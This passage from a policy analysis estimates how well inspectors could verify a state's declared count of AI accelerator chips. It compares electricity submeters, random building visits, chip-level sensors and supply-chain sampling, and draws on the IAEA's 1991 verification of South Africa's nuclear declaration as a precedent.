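| Submeters in every hall | 1.27 | 56% | 1.6 million |
| Submeters and chip mix | 1.17 | 80% | 1.4 million |
| Visits to 400 random buildings | 1.13 | 93% | 1.3 million |
| Submeters, chip mix and peak load | 1.10 | 99% | 1.2 million |

On their own, submeters and 100 visits help about equally, and knowing the chip mix helps far less. The mix would determine power per chip (p) to within about 6%, but p causes only 14% of the variance. If inspectors know which halls hold accelerators, submeters replace both s and PUE with a measurement, which the table assumes is accurate to 3%. Power per chip is then the largest unknown, so the chip mix is much more useful to someone who already has submeter readings. Submeters that also record peak load would remove most of the uncertainty about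 u, provided equipment at its peak draws 73% to 83% of its rating.

With random visits, inspectors could estimate the national count without knowing any of the four unknowns. They would need the electricity bill for every data-center building in the country, and would choose buildings at random with probability proportional to electricity use. At each chosen building, they would count the accelerators and divide by the energy on the bill. Multiplying the average number of accelerators per megawatt-hour by 60 million MWh would give the national estimate.

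The weakness of this method is that most of the chosen buildings would have no accelerators, so the result depends partly on the luck of the draw. With n visits, the typical error is

√(((1 + v²) / q − 1) / n)

Here q is the share of electricity that goes to AI buildings, and v is the typical variation in chips per megawatt-hour among those buildings. With q at 23% and v at 25%, the typical error is 19% for 100 visits and 9.5% for 400.

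Inspectors have to be able to choose which buildings they visit. If they could visit only the sites that the state had declared as AI data centers, they would find 1.0 million chips where the state said they were and learn nothing about the other 300,000. A state could also tamper with submeters or claim that certain buildings were military and closed to inspectors. If the closed buildings used 7% of the country's data-center electricity and were full of accelerators, they could contain all the undeclared chips.

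With the chip-level sensors that Baker and colleagues propose, inspectors could look for chips that use more power than their declared work requires, or declared work that runs more slowly than it should. However, extra power doesn't prove there are extra chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An operator might honestly declare a training run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips had done 1.5 times as many.

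### Checking against sales records and old logs

Tracing individual chips could be a far more powerful test than measuring electricity. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors verify the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from the factory to their destruction. In the example, where 23% of the country's chips are undeclared, a random sample of ten from a complete list would have a 93% chance of including at least one undeclared chip.

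The list from which chips are sampled would have to include every chip in the country, and sales records may omit some. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's computing capacity, and a sample drawn from legal sales would never include them. Honest owners also lose track of chips they resell or scrap, so a single missing chip is a reason to ask questions but not to accuse the owner.

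Worldwide, sales records still leave room for an omission of this size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 4.5 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data have no identified owner. About 1.1 million are in the total for China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the 4.5 million. The remainder would be only about 5% of the world's chips, but more than three times the number missing from the example declaration.

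Scher and colleagues also rate sales records above power monitoring for finding small clusters, though their ratings are judgments rather than test results. They consider power monitoring very useful for international verification of clusters with 10,000 H100e or more, but list no use for it for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. They rate supply-chain tracking as very useful down to their proposed limit of 16 H100e.

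Nuclear inspectors have tested an initial declaration against physical estimates before. South Africa gave the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspection agency, an inventory of its nuclear material as of September 30, 1991. It first offered the operating records of a closed enrichment plant, which the inspectors welcomed but considered insufficient. It then gave them access to every site they asked to see. The inspectors found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, but their calculations of how much uranium-235 had passed through two enrichment plants didn't quite balance. They made four more visits and went back through the historical records to investigate.

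According to an account published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, the inspectors could judge whether the declaration was complete only because South Africa had kept 15 years of operating records, against the rules. The closest equivalents for AI chips would be delivery notes, monthly electricity bills and submeter logs. A state that expected to join an agreement could start preserving them years before it had to declare anything.
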